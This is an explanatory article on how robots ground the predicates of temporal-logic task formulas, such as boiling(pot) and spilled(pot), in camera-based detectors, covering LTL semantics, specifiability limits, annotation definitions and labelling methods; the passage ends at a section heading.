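# Teaching robots to see whether a task condition holds: visual detectors for the predicates in logical specifications

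## Why a logical task formula needs a detector for every word

A task specification for a robot states precisely which sequences of events count as doing the task correctly. Roboticists often write specifications in temporal logic, a family of formal languages that computer scientists developed for checking hardware and software. A common choice is linear temporal logic (LTL), which adds operators for time, such as "eventually" and "always", to the ordinary "and", "or" and "not". An LTL formula has one exact meaning once its basic statements are defined. A computer can then test a recording of the robot's behaviour against the formula, or search for a plan that satisfies it.

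The difficulty is in the basic statements. A formula containing the word "boiling" doesn't constrain any actual pot until a program takes the robot's camera images and outputs true or false. The formula needs such a program, called a detector, for each of its words.

### Reading the formula

Take a kitchen robot that has to bring a pot of water to the boil without spilling any of it. In LTL the task is:

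F boiling(pot) ∧ G ¬spilled(pot)

From left to right, F means "eventually" (the letter stands for "future"), boiling(pot) means that the water in the pot is boiling, ∧ means "and", G means "always" (for "globally"), ¬ means "not", and spilled(pot) means that water from the pot is lying outside it. The whole formula means that eventually the pot boils, and at every moment the pot has not spilled.

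The order of G and ¬ matters. G ¬spilled(pot) forbids a spill at any time, whereas ¬G spilled(pot) only forbids the pot from being in a spilled state the whole time, so a robot that starts with an unspilled pot satisfies it even if it spills the pot later. Experts also confuse the two. *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control* (Tumova, Verhagen and Vahs, 2026) gives a mobile robot a formula that ends in ¬G epoxy and explains it as an instruction to avoid the epoxy floor, which would need G ¬epoxy.

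A predicate is a property of an object, such as boiling(x), or a relation between objects, such as in(x, y). Replacing the variables with specific objects gives a proposition, such as boiling(pot) or in(water, pot), which is true or false at each moment. A labelling function L takes the complete state of the world at one moment and returns the set of propositions that are true in it. With two propositions, boiling and spilled, L returns the empty set, {boiling}, {spilled} or {boiling, spilled}. As the world changes, L produces a sequence of these sets, called a trace. Tumova and colleagues describe adding an entry to the trace either whenever the set changes or at fixed intervals, and the second method suits a camera.

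The time operators are then conditions on a trace:

- F φ is true at a position if φ is true there or at some later position.
- G φ is true at a position if φ is true there and at every later position.
- φ₁ U φ₂ ("φ₁ until φ₂") is true at a position if φ₂ is true there or at some later position, and φ₁ is true at every position before that one, counting from the present.

U is the basic operator of the three, since F φ is the same as "true U φ" and G φ is the same as ¬F ¬φ. The boiling task does not need U, but a more careful version might use ¬lit(burner) U in(water, pot), which keeps the burner off until there is water in the pot. Definitions of U vary a little between works. In *Bayesian Inference of Temporal Task Specifications from Demonstrations*, Shah, Kamath and colleagues (2018) require φ₂ to hold at a strictly later time and φ₁ to hold up to and including that time. If the pot is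 already full at the start and the robot lights the burner at the next step, the run passes under the definition given earlier but fails under this one.

Standard LTL is defined over infinite traces, but kitchen recordings are finite. In LTLf, a version for finite sequences, "always" means through the end of the recording.

### Three pots, worked by hand

Suppose the robot takes a reading every two minutes, and suppose for now that every reading is correct.

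| Run | 0 min | 2 min | 4 min | 6 min | 8 min | F boiling | G ¬spilled | Whole formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | {} | {} | {} | {boiling} | {boiling} | true | true | true |
| Never boils | {} | {} | {} | {} | {} | false | true | false |
| Boils, then spills | {} | {} | {} | {boiling} | {boiling, spilled} | true | false | false |

In the first run, F boiling(pot) is true at minute 0 because "boiling" is in the set at minute 6. Checking G ¬spilled(pot) requires looking at all five sets, and none contains "spilled". Both halves are true, so the formula is true.

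The second run satisfies the safety half, since a pot on a cold hob never boils over, but it fails the first half because no set contains "boiling". In the third run the robot gets the water to boil, which satisfies the first half whatever happens afterwards. But the spill at minute 8 permanently violates the safety half. Even if the robot mopped the hob at minute 10 and the next set were empty, the formula would still be false, because G covers minute 8 as well.

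So a single reading is enough to make the first half permanently true or the second half permanently false. This is harmless when the readings are right.

### What a planner does with the same words

Planning is harder than checking a finished trace, because a planner has to find actions that will produce a trace that satisfies the formula. To do this, it needs a description of each action in the same vocabulary as the formula. *STRIPS* (Fikes and Nilsson, 1971) set the pattern that many later planners follow. Each action has preconditions, which must be true before the robot can carry it out, and effects, which consist of a list of statements that the action makes true and a list of statements that it makes false.

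For the kitchen, an engineer might write an action place(pot, burner) with the preconditions holding(pot) and clear(burner). Its effects make on(pot, burner) true and both preconditions false. A second action, heat(pot), would have the preconditions on(pot, burner) and in(water, pot) and the effect boiling(pot). The planner starts from a list of statements that are currently true, applies actions whose preconditions are on the list, updates the list after each action, and stops when the list contains the goal.

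The procedure adds boiling(pot) to the list because an engineer specified it as an effect of heat(pot), without checking whether any water is boiling. A robot that carries out the plan has to check whether the preconditions held and whether the effect occurred. Both checks need the same detectors as the formula.

### A correct plan for the wrong task

Formal synthesis goes further than ordinary planning by providing a proof. In the basic method that Tumova and colleagues describe, a program translates the formula into an automaton, a machine with finitely many states that tracks progress on the formula. The program then combines the automaton with a model of the robot and its surroundings, and searches the result for a path that meets the automaton's acceptance condition. If it finds one, the robot has a strategy that satisfies the formula; if no such path exists, no strategy can guarantee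 that the formula is satisfied.

The proof uses only the labels of the states. At each step the automaton moves according to L(s), the set of propositions that the labelling function L assigns to the model's current state s. The same proof steps would apply to any other labelling function, so the proof shows only that the sequence of labels satisfies the formula. Whether the kitchen also satisfies it depends on whether L assigns the right propositions to each state.

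L is easy to compute for some robots. In the mobile-robot example used throughout the same work, the propositions are places such as "kitchen" and "lab", so a floor plan and the robot's position determine which ones are true. A temperature probe in the water would make boiling(pot) nearly as easy to evaluate, because the robot would only have to compare the reading with a threshold. With a camera, the robot has to estimate L from pixels.

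Suppose the robot's program is to switch the burner on, wait until boiling(pot) is true, and switch the burner off. Its detector learned from images in which boiling pots had bubbles on the base, and few of the images showed hot water that was not boiling. At minute 6 the water is at 85 °C, with no steam and a still surface, but small bubbles cling to the base. The detector outputs true, the robot switches the burner off, and the water cools without having boiled.

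The trace built from the detector's outputs is {}, {}, {}, {boiling}, {}, and on that trace the formula is true. The real trace is five empty sets, the "never boils" run in the table, and on that one the formula is false. The robot has carried out a formally correct plan for a different task, roughly "eventually there are bubbles on the base of the pot, and it never spills". Running the verification again would not expose the mistake, since the verifier would read the same labels. It takes a source independent of the detector, such as a thermometer or a person standing at the hob. An error in the other detector does similar damage: if it misses a puddle of clear water on a dark hob, G ¬spilled(pot) stays true on paper. (Whether a pot with a few rising bubbles is "boiling" at all is a separate matter of definition.)

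Tumova and colleagues acknowledge that strong guarantees often rest on strong assumptions, and they list noisy perception first among the sources of uncertainty that cause problems on real robots. If the noise is random, the guarantee must also be probabilistic.

A better detector is not always available, even in principle. Sakçak, Shell and O'Kane (2025), in *Limits of specifiability for sensor-based robotic planning tasks*, treat a task as a set of complete histories, each of which records the world's states, the robot's actions and its observations. They then ask which tasks can still be specified using only part of each history. A task can be specified from that part if any two histories that match on it also agree on whether the robot did the task. One of their examples is a robot with no sensor in a corridor of ten cells, which may start in any cell and has to visit the leftmost one,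 cell 1. The task is trivial to specify in terms of true states, as "eventually cell 1". But suppose the robot keeps alternating between right and left, beginning with right. It has done the task if it started in cell 1, and it never will if it started in cell 2. Its actions are the same in both cases and it has no sensor to distinguish them, so no formula about actions and observations can express the task.

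In a kitchen, the same problem arises with a pot under a tight, opaque lid. If a boiling pot and a warm one produce the same images, no amount of training will let a detector tell them apart, and the engineer has to add a sensor or change the task. Sakçak and colleagues also point out that two formulas can look identical while one concerns the true state of the world and the other concerns the states that the robot considers possible. F boiling(pot) is ambiguous in this way, because a customer who wants tea means the actual state of the water, while a robot that relies on detector outputs has only an estimate of it.

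### Where the problem comes from

Programmers supplied the predicates for early symbolic robots. Between 1966 and 1972 the research institute SRI worked on Shakey, a mobile robot that could plan, find routes and rearrange simple objects. *Shakey the Robot* (Nilsson, 1984) reprints much of the project's documentation, including a table of the primitive predicates in the robot's world model, and credits the robot with only "a limited ability to perceive and model its environment". In the notation of STRIPS, the planner from the same laboratory, "push a box to place b" became ∃u (BOX(u) ∧ AT(u, b)), which means that some u is a box and is at b. The planner had only the symbols and the rules for rearranging them, without the meanings that an English speaker sees in BOX and AT.

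In *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, Harnad (1990) turned this into a general question about minds and machines: how can the meanings of symbols be "grounded in anything but other meaningless symbols"? Harnad compared the problem to learning Chinese from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary alone, where every definition leads only to more characters. *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) notes that formal notation does not solve the problem, applying the same point to first-order logic, the kind of logic that STRIPS used.

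In Harnad's proposed remedy, elementary symbols would name categories, and feature-detectors, some innate and some learned, would pick those categories out of sensory input. All other symbols would be combinations of the elementary ones. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) explains that he wanted both parts because a purely symbolic system can combine symbols but does not connect them to objects, while a purely connectionist one (a neural network, in today's terms) connects names to objects but cannot combine them. In a robot with an LTL formula and a set of trained detectors, the logic likewise combines the symbols, and the detectors connect them to sensory input.

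As *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) stresses, Harnad wanted symbols whose meaning is intrinsic to the system and does not depend on anyone's interpretation of them. A kitchen robot needs less than this. Its formula works if the detector agrees with competent people about when pots are boiling, across the pots the robot will encounter, even if the robot has no concept of boiling. Grounding in this practical sense means tying a symbol to what it refers to in perception, and one can measure how well a detector does this.

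Later robots learned such ties from demonstrations, which are recordings of someone carrying out the task. Chao, Cakmak and Thomaz (2011), in *Towards Grounding Concepts for Transfer in Goal Learning from Demonstration*, had five people teach a humanoid robot named Simon to tidy a table, with tasks such as putting markers on a shelf or green tea bags on the right-hand side. An overhead camera supplied a few hand-chosen features for each object, including its colour, number of corners and position. The system compared the states before and after each demonstration, treated any changes as clues to the goal, and fitted a region of feature space to the examples. The regions for the first two tasks corresponded to "green", "tea bag" and "on the shelf". The system also learned "left side of the table", though no instruction had mentioned it, because the teachers had picked up tea bags that were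 not yet on the right.

Reusing concepts mainly reduced the number of examples needed. On three later tasks, models with the reused concepts covered 75 to 86 per cent of the demonstrations, two or three points more than models without them. Learning "on the shelf" from scratch takes at least four examples, while recognising it again takes one. Some concepts, such as "anywhere on the table", were useless. A method that compares only the first and last states is also poorly suited to a condition like G ¬spilled(pot), because neither state shows a spill that somebody wiped up in between.

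Gleyzer's undergraduate thesis at Brown University, *Weakly-Supervised Classifier Learning via Temporal Logic* (2019), added temporal formulas to the training data. The learner receives whole sequences, each with a formula that it satisfies, and must learn what the propositions look like. In the motivating case, someone walks a robot through a house and gives it the formula for "go to the kitchen and then go to the bedroom", and the robot should learn to recognise both rooms. The experiments used no robot, only a 4 × 4 grid and images of handwritten digits. With two formulas about the order of digits, the classifier reached 97 per cent accuracy on unseen images. In one grid trial, the formula was "eventually always green" and only the last four squares of the route were supposed to be green, but the classifier marked every square on the route green, which also satisfies the formula.

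### Learning the formula is a different job

Much of the work on "learning task specifications from demonstrations" goes in the opposite direction from Gleyzer's. Shah and colleagues, for example, infer the LTL formula itself from demonstrations. Each candidate formula has three parts: conditions that must always hold, subtasks that the robot must eventually complete, and an order among the subtasks. The boiling formula fits this template, with G ¬spilled(pot) in the first part and F boiling(pot) in the second. Their program weighs candidates by Bayes' rule, and one version favours the more demanding of two formulas when the demonstrations satisfy both. The inferred formulas overlapped with the true ones by more than 90 per cent in a simulated navigation task and in the real task of setting a dinner table.

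The method assumes that the propositions and their labelling functions are known in advance. In the dinner-table task, for example, one given predicate was true when the demonstrator's wrists came too close to the centrepiece. The method has to determine only which propositions belong in the formula, and where.

This assumption matters because detector errors can corrupt the learned formula as well as the robot's judgment of whether it holds. Shah and colleagues set their method so that one demonstration that violates a candidate formula cancels the support of four that satisfy it. If a spill detector raised a false alarm during one clean demonstration, that recording would count heavily against G ¬spilled(pot), and the program might drop the safety condition from the task.

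Translating a spoken command into a formula is a third job. *Robotic Language Grounding* (Liu, 2025) covers it at length, with formulas such as F(book ∧ F(desk ∧ F(juice ∧ F desk))) for fetching a book and then a bottle of juice. Even with a perfect translation, the robot will fail if it cannot tell the juice from the book. In the boiling task, the formula is fixed and correct, so the remaining job is to build a detector for each of its two words.

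To ground predicates such as "boiling" and "spilled", someone first has to define them precisely enough for a sensor to determine whether they hold. The next step is to collect examples, usually from demonstrations, and label single frames or, where that costs too much, whole recordings. An engineer can train a detector on these examples or instead use a vision–language model, which is pretrained on images and text and can answer questions about a picture. Either way, the detector gives one answer per frame. The robot has to combine hundreds of these answers to judge whether the formula holds, then plan and act even though some of them are wrong. Spills need separate treatment, because a detector that outputs true only once the water is on the hob is too late to prevent the spill. Before the robot works near people, someone also has to measure how often its detectors are wrong in new kitchens.

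## Defining a predicate so that a sensor can check it

In a simulator, an engineer can define a predicate by setting a threshold on a stored quantity. The simulated home in *iGibson 2.0* (Li, Xia and colleagues, 2021) stores temperature, wetness and similar quantities for its objects, and predicates such as Cooked and Frozen are thresholds on these. *BEHAVIOR-1K* (2024), a benchmark of 1,000 simulated household activities, has a checking function for every predicate it uses. The function for OnTopOf, for example, uses the positions of two objects and whether they touch.

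Such numbers are not available in a real kitchen. Instead, a person labels video using the engineer's written definition, which has to state the decisions that a simulator's programmers make in code.

### Which objects, and in what order

The order of the places matters because in(water, pot) describes a filled pot, whereas in(pot, water) describes a pot lying in a full sink. Boiling(x) has only one place, but the engineer still has to decide what fills it. Boiling(pot) suits a camera better than boiling(water), even though only the water boils, because a pot keeps its outline as it moves and water doesn't. *STRAND* (2026), a benchmark for models that monitor objects in video, admits an object only if a person can point to the same one at two separate times from visual evidence alone. A pot passes this test, but a cupful of water poured into a sink does not.

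If the definition doesn't specify which object it applies to, annotators don't know which one to mark. For *Ego4D* (2021), a large collection of first-person video, they had to mark the object that each action changes. When someone cut grass with a lawn mower, it was unclear whether that object was the grass or the levers on the mower.

Spilled(pot) names only the pot, but whether it holds also depends on the water and where the water came from. If the definition only requires a wet hob, a dripping sponge can make it true.

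### State or event

A spill may take a second, while its consequences last much longer. The engineer could therefore choose between three predicates:

- spilling(pot), an event, which is true only while water is going over the rim;
- spilled(pot), a state, which is true as long as the water lies outside the pot;
- has_spilled(pot), which becomes true at the spill and stays true even after someone mops up.

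On a complete and correct trace, "always not" gives the same verdict with all three predicates, but they differ in what a camera can check. A camera that takes a reading every two minutes will almost certainly miss the event. It also can't determine has_spilled from a picture of a clean hob, because the answer depends on the past. iGibson handles such cases by storing the relevant history in the current state. It records the highest temperature each object has reached, so a cooked fish remains Cooked after it cools, whereas Frozen depends on the current temperature.

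The middle option is enough for the boiling task because, under G, a single true reading counts permanently. The readings only have to be frequent enough that nobody could mop up a spill between two of them.

Boiling(pot) is also a state, and it becomes false soon after the burner is turned off. The formula F boiling(pot) requires only that the pot boil at some point, which is enough for making tea. A cook about to add pasta needs a different formula, because the pot must be boiling at that moment.

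### Where the change becomes true, and for how long

Water on a burner goes through stages. Small bubbles cling to the base, then bubbles rise and vanish, then large ones break the surface near one edge, and finally the whole surface churns. A thermometer doesn't entirely remove the need to choose which stage counts as boiling, because the boiling point falls with altitude.

Much real footage shows objects between two clear states. In *Learning Object State Changes in Videos* (2023), 30 trained annotators marked when an object was in its initial state, in transition and in its end state across 62.5 hours of how-to video. The transition took up 25.9 per cent of the time, more than the initial state (19.8 per cent) or the end state (16.9 per cent). A true-or-false predicate needs a definition that classifies that quarter of the video as either true or false.

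A robot monitoring a gradual change can't skip the ambiguous period between the two states, because that is when it has to decide, for example, whether to switch a burner off. The annotation guidelines of *SPOC* (2025), a project on objects that change state gradually, require that the change not be "too ambiguous" and that annotators can recognise both states. This produces cleaner labels but leaves out ambiguous cases that the robot has to handle.

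The engineer should place the boundary according to which error does more harm. For tea, a late boundary is sensible because waiting until the whole surface churns wastes only a little gas, whereas an early "true" leaves the customer with water that never boiled. For spills, the boundary should be low but above zero, because churning water spits droplets, and counting every droplet as a spill would mark most successful runs as failures.

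Boiling also needs a minimum duration, because salt thrown into hot water makes it foam for a moment, and a single frame of the foam can look like boiling. The engineer can write "for at least five seconds" into the predicate, but then annotators have to watch video instead of labelling single frames. Alternatively, the engineer can put the duration in the formula, using a version of LTL with time limits. With one reading per second, F G[0,4] churning(pot) requires five true readings in a row, and annotators can label single frames for churning(pot). A spill needs no minimum duration, since a small puddle on a hot hob can boil away within seconds.

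### When people draw the line in different places

Suppose two annotators label the same recording without a written definition. One marks "boiling" from the first rising bubbles, at 5:10, and the other waits until the surface churns, at 7:00. Both stop at 8:00, when the burner turns off. Their labels conflict for 110 seconds. Intersection over union, a common measure of agreement, divides the time both marked by the time at least one marked, which here gives 60/170, or 0.35.

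In *Trespassing the Boundaries*, Moltisanti, Wray and colleagues (2017) measured how closely annotators agree on when an action, such as opening a door, begins and ends in first-person video. Five annotators who knew only the name of the action reached an average overlap of 0.63, while others who had explicit definitions of the beginning and end reached 0.83. The definitions weren't easy to use, and only a quarter of the crowd workers who received them answered the control questions correctly. After three people relabelled a whole dataset using the definitions, the accuracy of an action recogniser rose from 61.2 to 65.6 per cent. Some of that gain may come from the test clips, which also had new boundaries.

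There is less evidence on states. In *Out of Sight, Out of Mind?*, Ma, Liufu and Gkioxari (2026) showed three people 180 computer-generated videos of processes such as pouring and melting, and asked whether the change had continued while it was hidden from view. On average, two people gave the same yes-or-no answer 74.7 per cent of the time. Generated videos can contain impossible physics, so people might agree more about real processes.

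Training annotators, or at least selecting them, helps a lot. The five annotators of *SVCBench* (2026), a benchmark for counting events and state changes in video, studied written criteria, practised on examples and had to pass a consistency test before starting. Their Cohen's kappa, a measure on which 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, was at least 0.82 in every category. But people who kept disagreeing would have failed the consistency test, so the figure is weak evidence of how far ordinary users of a kitchen robot would agree. None of these works gives a separate figure for boiling or spills.

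Any remaining disagreement between people limits the detector's score. If 70 per cent of people would call a frame boiling, a detector does best by answering "true", which matches a randomly chosen person 70 per cent of the time. Two randomly chosen people match each other with probability 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58. If a fifth of all frames are like this and everyone agrees about the rest, the best possible detector scores 94 per cent, however much training data it has.

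Two people would agree on only 91.6 per cent of the same frames, so the cap is somewhat higher than this. Ma and colleagues treat agreement between people as the practical ceiling for an automatic judge. But in their results, a judge built on a vision–language model agreed with people 79.5 per cent of the time on the question about hidden changes, more often than people agreed with each other.

A strict written definition removes most of the disagreement from the labels, but some customers will still call a correctly labelled pot "not really boiling".

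### Whether "unknown" is an answer

A lid, steam or the robot's own arm will eventually hide the pot. Many planners keep a list of true statements and treat any statement missing from it as false, which is called the closed-world assumption. Under the open-world assumption, a missing statement may be true or false.

Under the closed-world assumption, a predicate counts as false unless the robot's camera detects that it is true. If the robot can't see the pot boil, boiling(pot) counts as false and the robot keeps heating, which is usually just wasteful. Missing a spill is more serious because spilled(pot) also counts as false, so a run with the lens covered would satisfy G ¬spilled(pot) and count as safe even if the pot spilled.

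The remedy is to allow a third label, "unknown", for each reading. F boiling(pot) is then true if any reading of boiling(pot) is true, false if all are false, and unknown otherwise. G ¬spilled(pot) is false if any reading of spilled(pot) is true, true if all are false, and unknown otherwise.

Repeating the last visible label is a poor substitute, because water keeps heating when nobody is looking. Letting a video-generating model fill in the gap is not safe either. Ma and colleagues prompted two commercial models to generate such processes, and the change progressed in 84.6 per cent of videos with a clear view but in only 17.4 per cent of those with an interrupted view. Although they tested how well the models generate video, not how well they judge it, the results give little reason to trust the models here.

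*STRAND* has a useful rule that annotators record only facts they can observe, not ones they can only infer. If an annotator labels a covered pot "boiling" because the burner has been on for ten minutes, the detector will train on an image that doesn't show whether the pot is boiling. A later program can infer that from the burner's timer.

### What the robot's observations can settle

If the honest label would be "unknown" in every run, the predicate is wrong for that robot. Sakçak and colleagues state the test that the corridor task failed in terms of a model of the robot, which contains:

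- a set of states X, with a subset X₀ of possible starting states;
- a set of actions U and a set of observations Y;
- a function f, where f(x, u) is the set of states that may follow when the robot takes action u in state x;
- a function h, where h(x, u, x′) is the set of observations that the robot may receive when action u takes it from x to x′.

The task T is again the set of complete histories that count as success. Let c be the function that deletes the states from a history and keeps the actions and observations. The robot's data are enough to pose the task if

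c⁻¹(c(T)) = T.

Here c(T) is what the successes look like to the robot, and applying c⁻¹ to it gives every possible history that looks the same as a success. The equation fails if any of those histories is a failure, as happens for F boiling(pot) when the pot is under an opaque lid.

The test compares whole histories, so a proposition can pass even when single images are ambiguous. A wet patch on the hob looks the same whether it came from the pot or a sponge, but earlier frames may show water going over the rim. One robot in the same work starts in one of two mirror-image positions. A single reading of "light" or "dark" is enough to determine which one, and because the robot's movements are exact, its position can be calculated from then on.

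If a proposition fails, the designer may be able to change any part of the model. A new sensor changes h. In the kitchen, it might be a temperature probe or a thermal camera, since a colour camera can't detect heat. A new action, such as lifting the lid, changes U. The designer can also restrict the starting states. If every run begins with one litre of water at 20 °C on a burner of known power, the time since the burner came on gives information about the water. As a last resort, the designer can change T, for example to "steam has been coming out of the vent for 30 seconds", provided the customer accepts that as the task.

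Rewriting the formula in terms of what the robot knows doesn't solve the problem, because Sakçak and colleagues prove that any task that can be posed through the sets of states the robot considers possible can also be posed through its actions and observations. They also prove that if an LTL formula about true states specifies a task, and the task passes the test, then some LTL formula about actions and observations specifies it too. The engineer can therefore write F boiling(pot) about the real water and know that a translation exists, but someone still has to build the detector.

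The model represents what is possible but not how likely it is. If a warm pot could produce the same images as a boiling one from start to finish, even once in a thousand runs, the task fails the test, although a detector might be right in the other 999. Few camera tasks would pass such a strict test, so it is more useful for catching cases like the lid, where no detector could do better than guessing.

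### Fitting the boundary to demonstrations

When the robot can measure the relevant quantity but nobody knows the right threshold, the engineer can leave the threshold as a parameter and fit it to demonstrations. *Learning temporal logic formulas from suboptimal demonstrations* (Chou, Ozay and Berenson, 2021) defines a proposition as true when g(κ, θ) ≤ 0. Here κ is a quantity computed from the robot's state, such as the position of its hand, and θ is a list of unknown numbers, such as the six limits of a box in space.

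Chou and colleagues' method assumes that the demonstrator satisfies the formula while keeping some measure, such as path length, close to its minimum. If the hand swings out to the left instead of taking a shorter, straight path, something in the formula must have required the detour, and the shape of the detour shows where the edge of the region lies.

The Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions, the standard equations for a minimum under constraints, make this precise. To see how they work on the pot, let b(t) be the share of the water's surface that bubbles are breaking after heating time t, and suppose that b rises steadily. Let boiling(pot) mean b ≥ θ, with θ unknown. A cook who wants to finish as soon as possible will

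minimise t, subject to θ − b(t) ≤ 0.

The KKT conditions add a multiplier λ ≥ 0, which can be positive only when the constraint is exactly at its limit:

1 − λ b′(t) = 0 and λ(θ − b(t)) = 0.

The first equation cannot hold if λ = 0, so the second gives b(t) = θ. The threshold is therefore the state of the surface when the cook switches off the burner. Chou and colleagues solve a larger version of this problem, with many time steps, several regions and all the demonstrations at once.

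When several values of θ fit the demonstrations, the method identifies the values of κ for which the proposition is true under every θ that fits, and those for which it is false under every θ that fits. Chou and colleagues prove that these sets are conservative, meaning that the first lies entirely inside the true region and the second entirely outside it. The remaining values of κ stay undecided and could naturally be labeled "unknown". In a simulation of a quadrotor inspecting a building, both sets grew with each demonstration and matched the true regions exactly after four.

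The proof assumes that the formula's structure and the cost are known, and that the true region has the assumed shape. It also assumes that each demonstration is locally optimal, meaning that no small change would lower its cost without breaking a constraint. A demonstration is not locally optimal if the cook answers the phone while the water boils and switches it off late. The surface at switch-off is then well past the true threshold, so the fitted θ is too high. Water above the fitted threshold is still boiling, but the claim that no water below it is boiling is now false.

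For imperfect demonstrations, a relaxed version of the method searches for the θ that violates the equations least. Chou and colleagues acknowledge that the fitted regions can be sensitive to poor demonstrations. In their simulated drink-serving task, which used two human demonstrations, two regions were slightly smaller than the initial estimates because a tighter box reduced the error in the equations.

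The method is attractive for spills because it needs no examples of failure. In *Explaining Multi-stage Tasks by Learning Temporal Logic Formulas from Suboptimal Demonstrations*, the conference version of the work, Chou and colleagues note that asking a demonstrator to spill a drink can be unsafe. But their robot learns a range of hand orientations to keep while it holds the cup, which is a substitute for spilled(cup). A careful demonstrator who keeps the cup level never reaches the limit of that range, and so provides little information about where it is.

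The guarantee also covers only κ, not errors in computing b from pixels. For boiling, a written rule is probably more reliable than a fitted threshold, because people rarely switch off a burner as soon as they could. Fitting works better for quantities that people handle well but can't put into words, such as how far a full pot can tilt.

### Definitions an annotator can apply

The numbers here are conventions, chosen for making tea with a camera that looks down at the hob.

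| | boiling(pot) | spilled(pot) |
|---|---|---|
| Object | The named pot, judged by the water in it | The named pot, judged by water that has left it |
| True | Large bubbles break at least half of the visible water surface for five seconds or more without a pause | A patch of water at least 2 cm across lies on the hob or worktop, and the recording shows that it came from the pot |
| First true frame | The first frame of that period | The first frame that shows the patch; one frame is enough |
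| Last true frame | The last frame before bubbles break less than half of the surface | The last frame before someone wipes the patch up or it dries |
| Still false | Bubbles on the base; a few rising bubbles; steam alone; foam that settles within five seconds | Single droplets; condensation; water that was there at the start; water that the robot pours into another container on purpose |
| Unknown | Less than half of the water surface is in view | No patch counts as true, but something hides part of the hob or worktop, or the source of a patch is not visible |

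Under these rules, the pot at 85 °C with bubbles on its base is not boiling, and neither is one with a few rising bubbles. A splash that sizzles away after two seconds counts as a spill for those two seconds, which is enough to violate the formula. An annotator can look ahead and mark the first churning frame as true, but the five-second rule means a robot watching live has to wait five seconds before it can do the same. The definition of spilled(pot) leaves out the floor because this camera can't see it. A robot that carries the pot across the room needs a wider definition and a second camera.

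## Labelling demonstrations and training a detector

With written definitions of boiling(pot) and spilled(pot), an engineer can train a detector like any other image classifier. The engineer collects images, labels each one "true" or "false" (which takes most of the effort), and adjusts a neural network until its outputs match the labels.

The obvious way to get labels is to have a person watch each recording and mark every frame. This takes little work for the boiling task because both propositions describe states that last for a while. The annotator only has to mark the moments when a state changes, and a program can fill in the frames between. The typical error is marking a change a few seconds too early or too late.

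Labelling takes much more work as the vocabulary grows, because a two-place predicate produces a proposition for every ordered pair of objects. Migimatsu and Bohg (2021), in *Grounding Predicates through Actions*, cite a collection of 5,000 photographs in which 70 predicates and 100 objects give 693,000 possible propositions. Their own vocabulary has only 151 propositions, but at an estimated ten minutes per video, one person would still need about 2,760 eight-hour days to label the 132,853 videos they used.

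Cheaper methods take the labels from something already known about the recording, such as when it ended or what the person was doing.

### Final frames, speech and gaze

A teacher usually stops a demonstration when the task is done, so the final frame provides an example of the goal with almost no extra work. Chao and colleagues taught their robot Simon to tidy a table this way, using only a spoken command or an on-screen button to mark the start and end of each demonstration.

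All the goal examples are positive, however, and a detector must also output "false" when the condition doesn't hold. Chao and colleagues accepted a new object if its features lay within 2.5 standard deviations of the examples along each main direction of variation, a limit they chose by trial. A robot trained on final frames typically errs by learning everything they have in common. If every recording of the boiling task ends with a hand on the burner knob, the robot learns the hand as part of "boiling". The last frame may also show still water if the cook turns off the burner before walking over to stop the camera.

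*Learning Compositional Behaviors from Demonstration and Language* (2025) uses recordings that someone has divided into named behaviours with known effects. It carries each label forward through later frames until another behaviour changes it. For example, a pot on the burner is labelled as on the burner in every frame until somebody lifts it, which gives the classifier far more varied images than the first and last frames alone. The method works less well for boiling, because water stops boiling by itself some time after the burner goes off, and no behaviour marks the moment.

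People also talk while they demonstrate, and tend to look at what they are handling. In *Grounding Symbols in Multi-Modal Instructions*, Hristov, Penkov and colleagues (2017) used both speech and gaze to label images of building blocks. Their program parsed each sentence of a person's narration, used eye tracking to work out which block the sentence was about, and labelled an image of that block with words such as "blue" and "cube". A quarter of the roughly 2,000 training images had wrong labels, in line with the known error rate of the gaze method.

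To limit the effect of wrong labels, Hristov and colleagues fitted a normal distribution to each feature of the images for a word, dropped images more than two standard deviations from the mean, and fitted again. They then kept the features that varied little, reasoning that blue things differ in size but not in colour. The system recognised 93 per cent of colours but only 56 per cent of shapes. The low score for shapes probably had less to do with wrong labels than with the choice of features, since the only one related to shape was the object's area in pixels. The system also gave 16 of 20 unfamiliar shapes a familiar name, and confused a rubber duck with one of the blocks.

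Narration might work for boiling, because a cook may well say "it's boiling", though a few seconds late. It helps little with spills, because cooks don't usually mention that a pot hasn't spilled.

### A second sensor used only for labelling

An engineer can also add a sensor for the training runs and remove it afterwards. For boiling(pot), a temperature probe could label every frame. The probe would also have to be in the water when it isn't boiling, or the detector could learn to recognise the probe instead of boiling water.

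Water outside a pot is harder, because it is transparent and depth cameras often fail to register it. *Detection and Tracking of Liquids with Fully Convolutional Networks* (2016) proposed heating the water. Hot water looks the same as cold water to a colour camera but stands out to a thermal one. Schenck and Fox (2017), in *Perceiving and Reasoning About Liquids Using Fully Convolutional Networks*, used this method with a two-armed robot that made 1,009 pours in front of both cameras.

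Schenck and Fox used a printed checkerboard to align the images from the two cameras. They shone a bright light on it, which warmed the dark squares more than the light ones and made the corners visible to both cameras. From the matching corners, they computed a transformation between the two images. They then scaled the temperatures in each frame to run from 0 to 1 and labelled every pixel above 0.6 as water. Some pours used an empty container, which gave the network examples of the pouring movement without water.

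The method's typical error is to label other hot things as liquid, because a thermal camera measures heat. Schenck and Fox insulated the containers they poured from, swapped the receiving container after each pour so that it could cool, and dipped the lid of a mug in cold water between trials. The method would be nearly useless on a lit hob but could still work for warm water on a cool worktop. Thermal cameras are also expensive, as *Visual Closed-Loop Control for Pouring Liquids* (2016) points out.

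The robot sometimes missed the container, and the water soaked into a towel on the table. Schenck and Fox removed the pixels of absorbed water from the labels, because it looks different from water in a bowl. That was sensible for a robot learning to pour, but it would remove the positive examples needed to train a detector for spilled(pot) on the same videos.

Automatic labels also did little to help detectors generalise. Schenck and Fox scored their networks by the area under the precision–recall curve, which is 100 per cent for a perfect detector. Precision is the share of "true" outputs that are correct, and recall is the share of true cases that the detector finds. A network with memory that took colour images reached 95.1 per cent on its training videos but 23.7 per cent on 20 pours into unfamiliar containers. The best network on the unfamiliar containers, which took greyscale images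 and an estimate of each pixel's motion, reached 49.4 per cent. The training data had labels for every pixel but only six receiving containers, which were too few for the networks to generalise well.

### Labels from the name of the action

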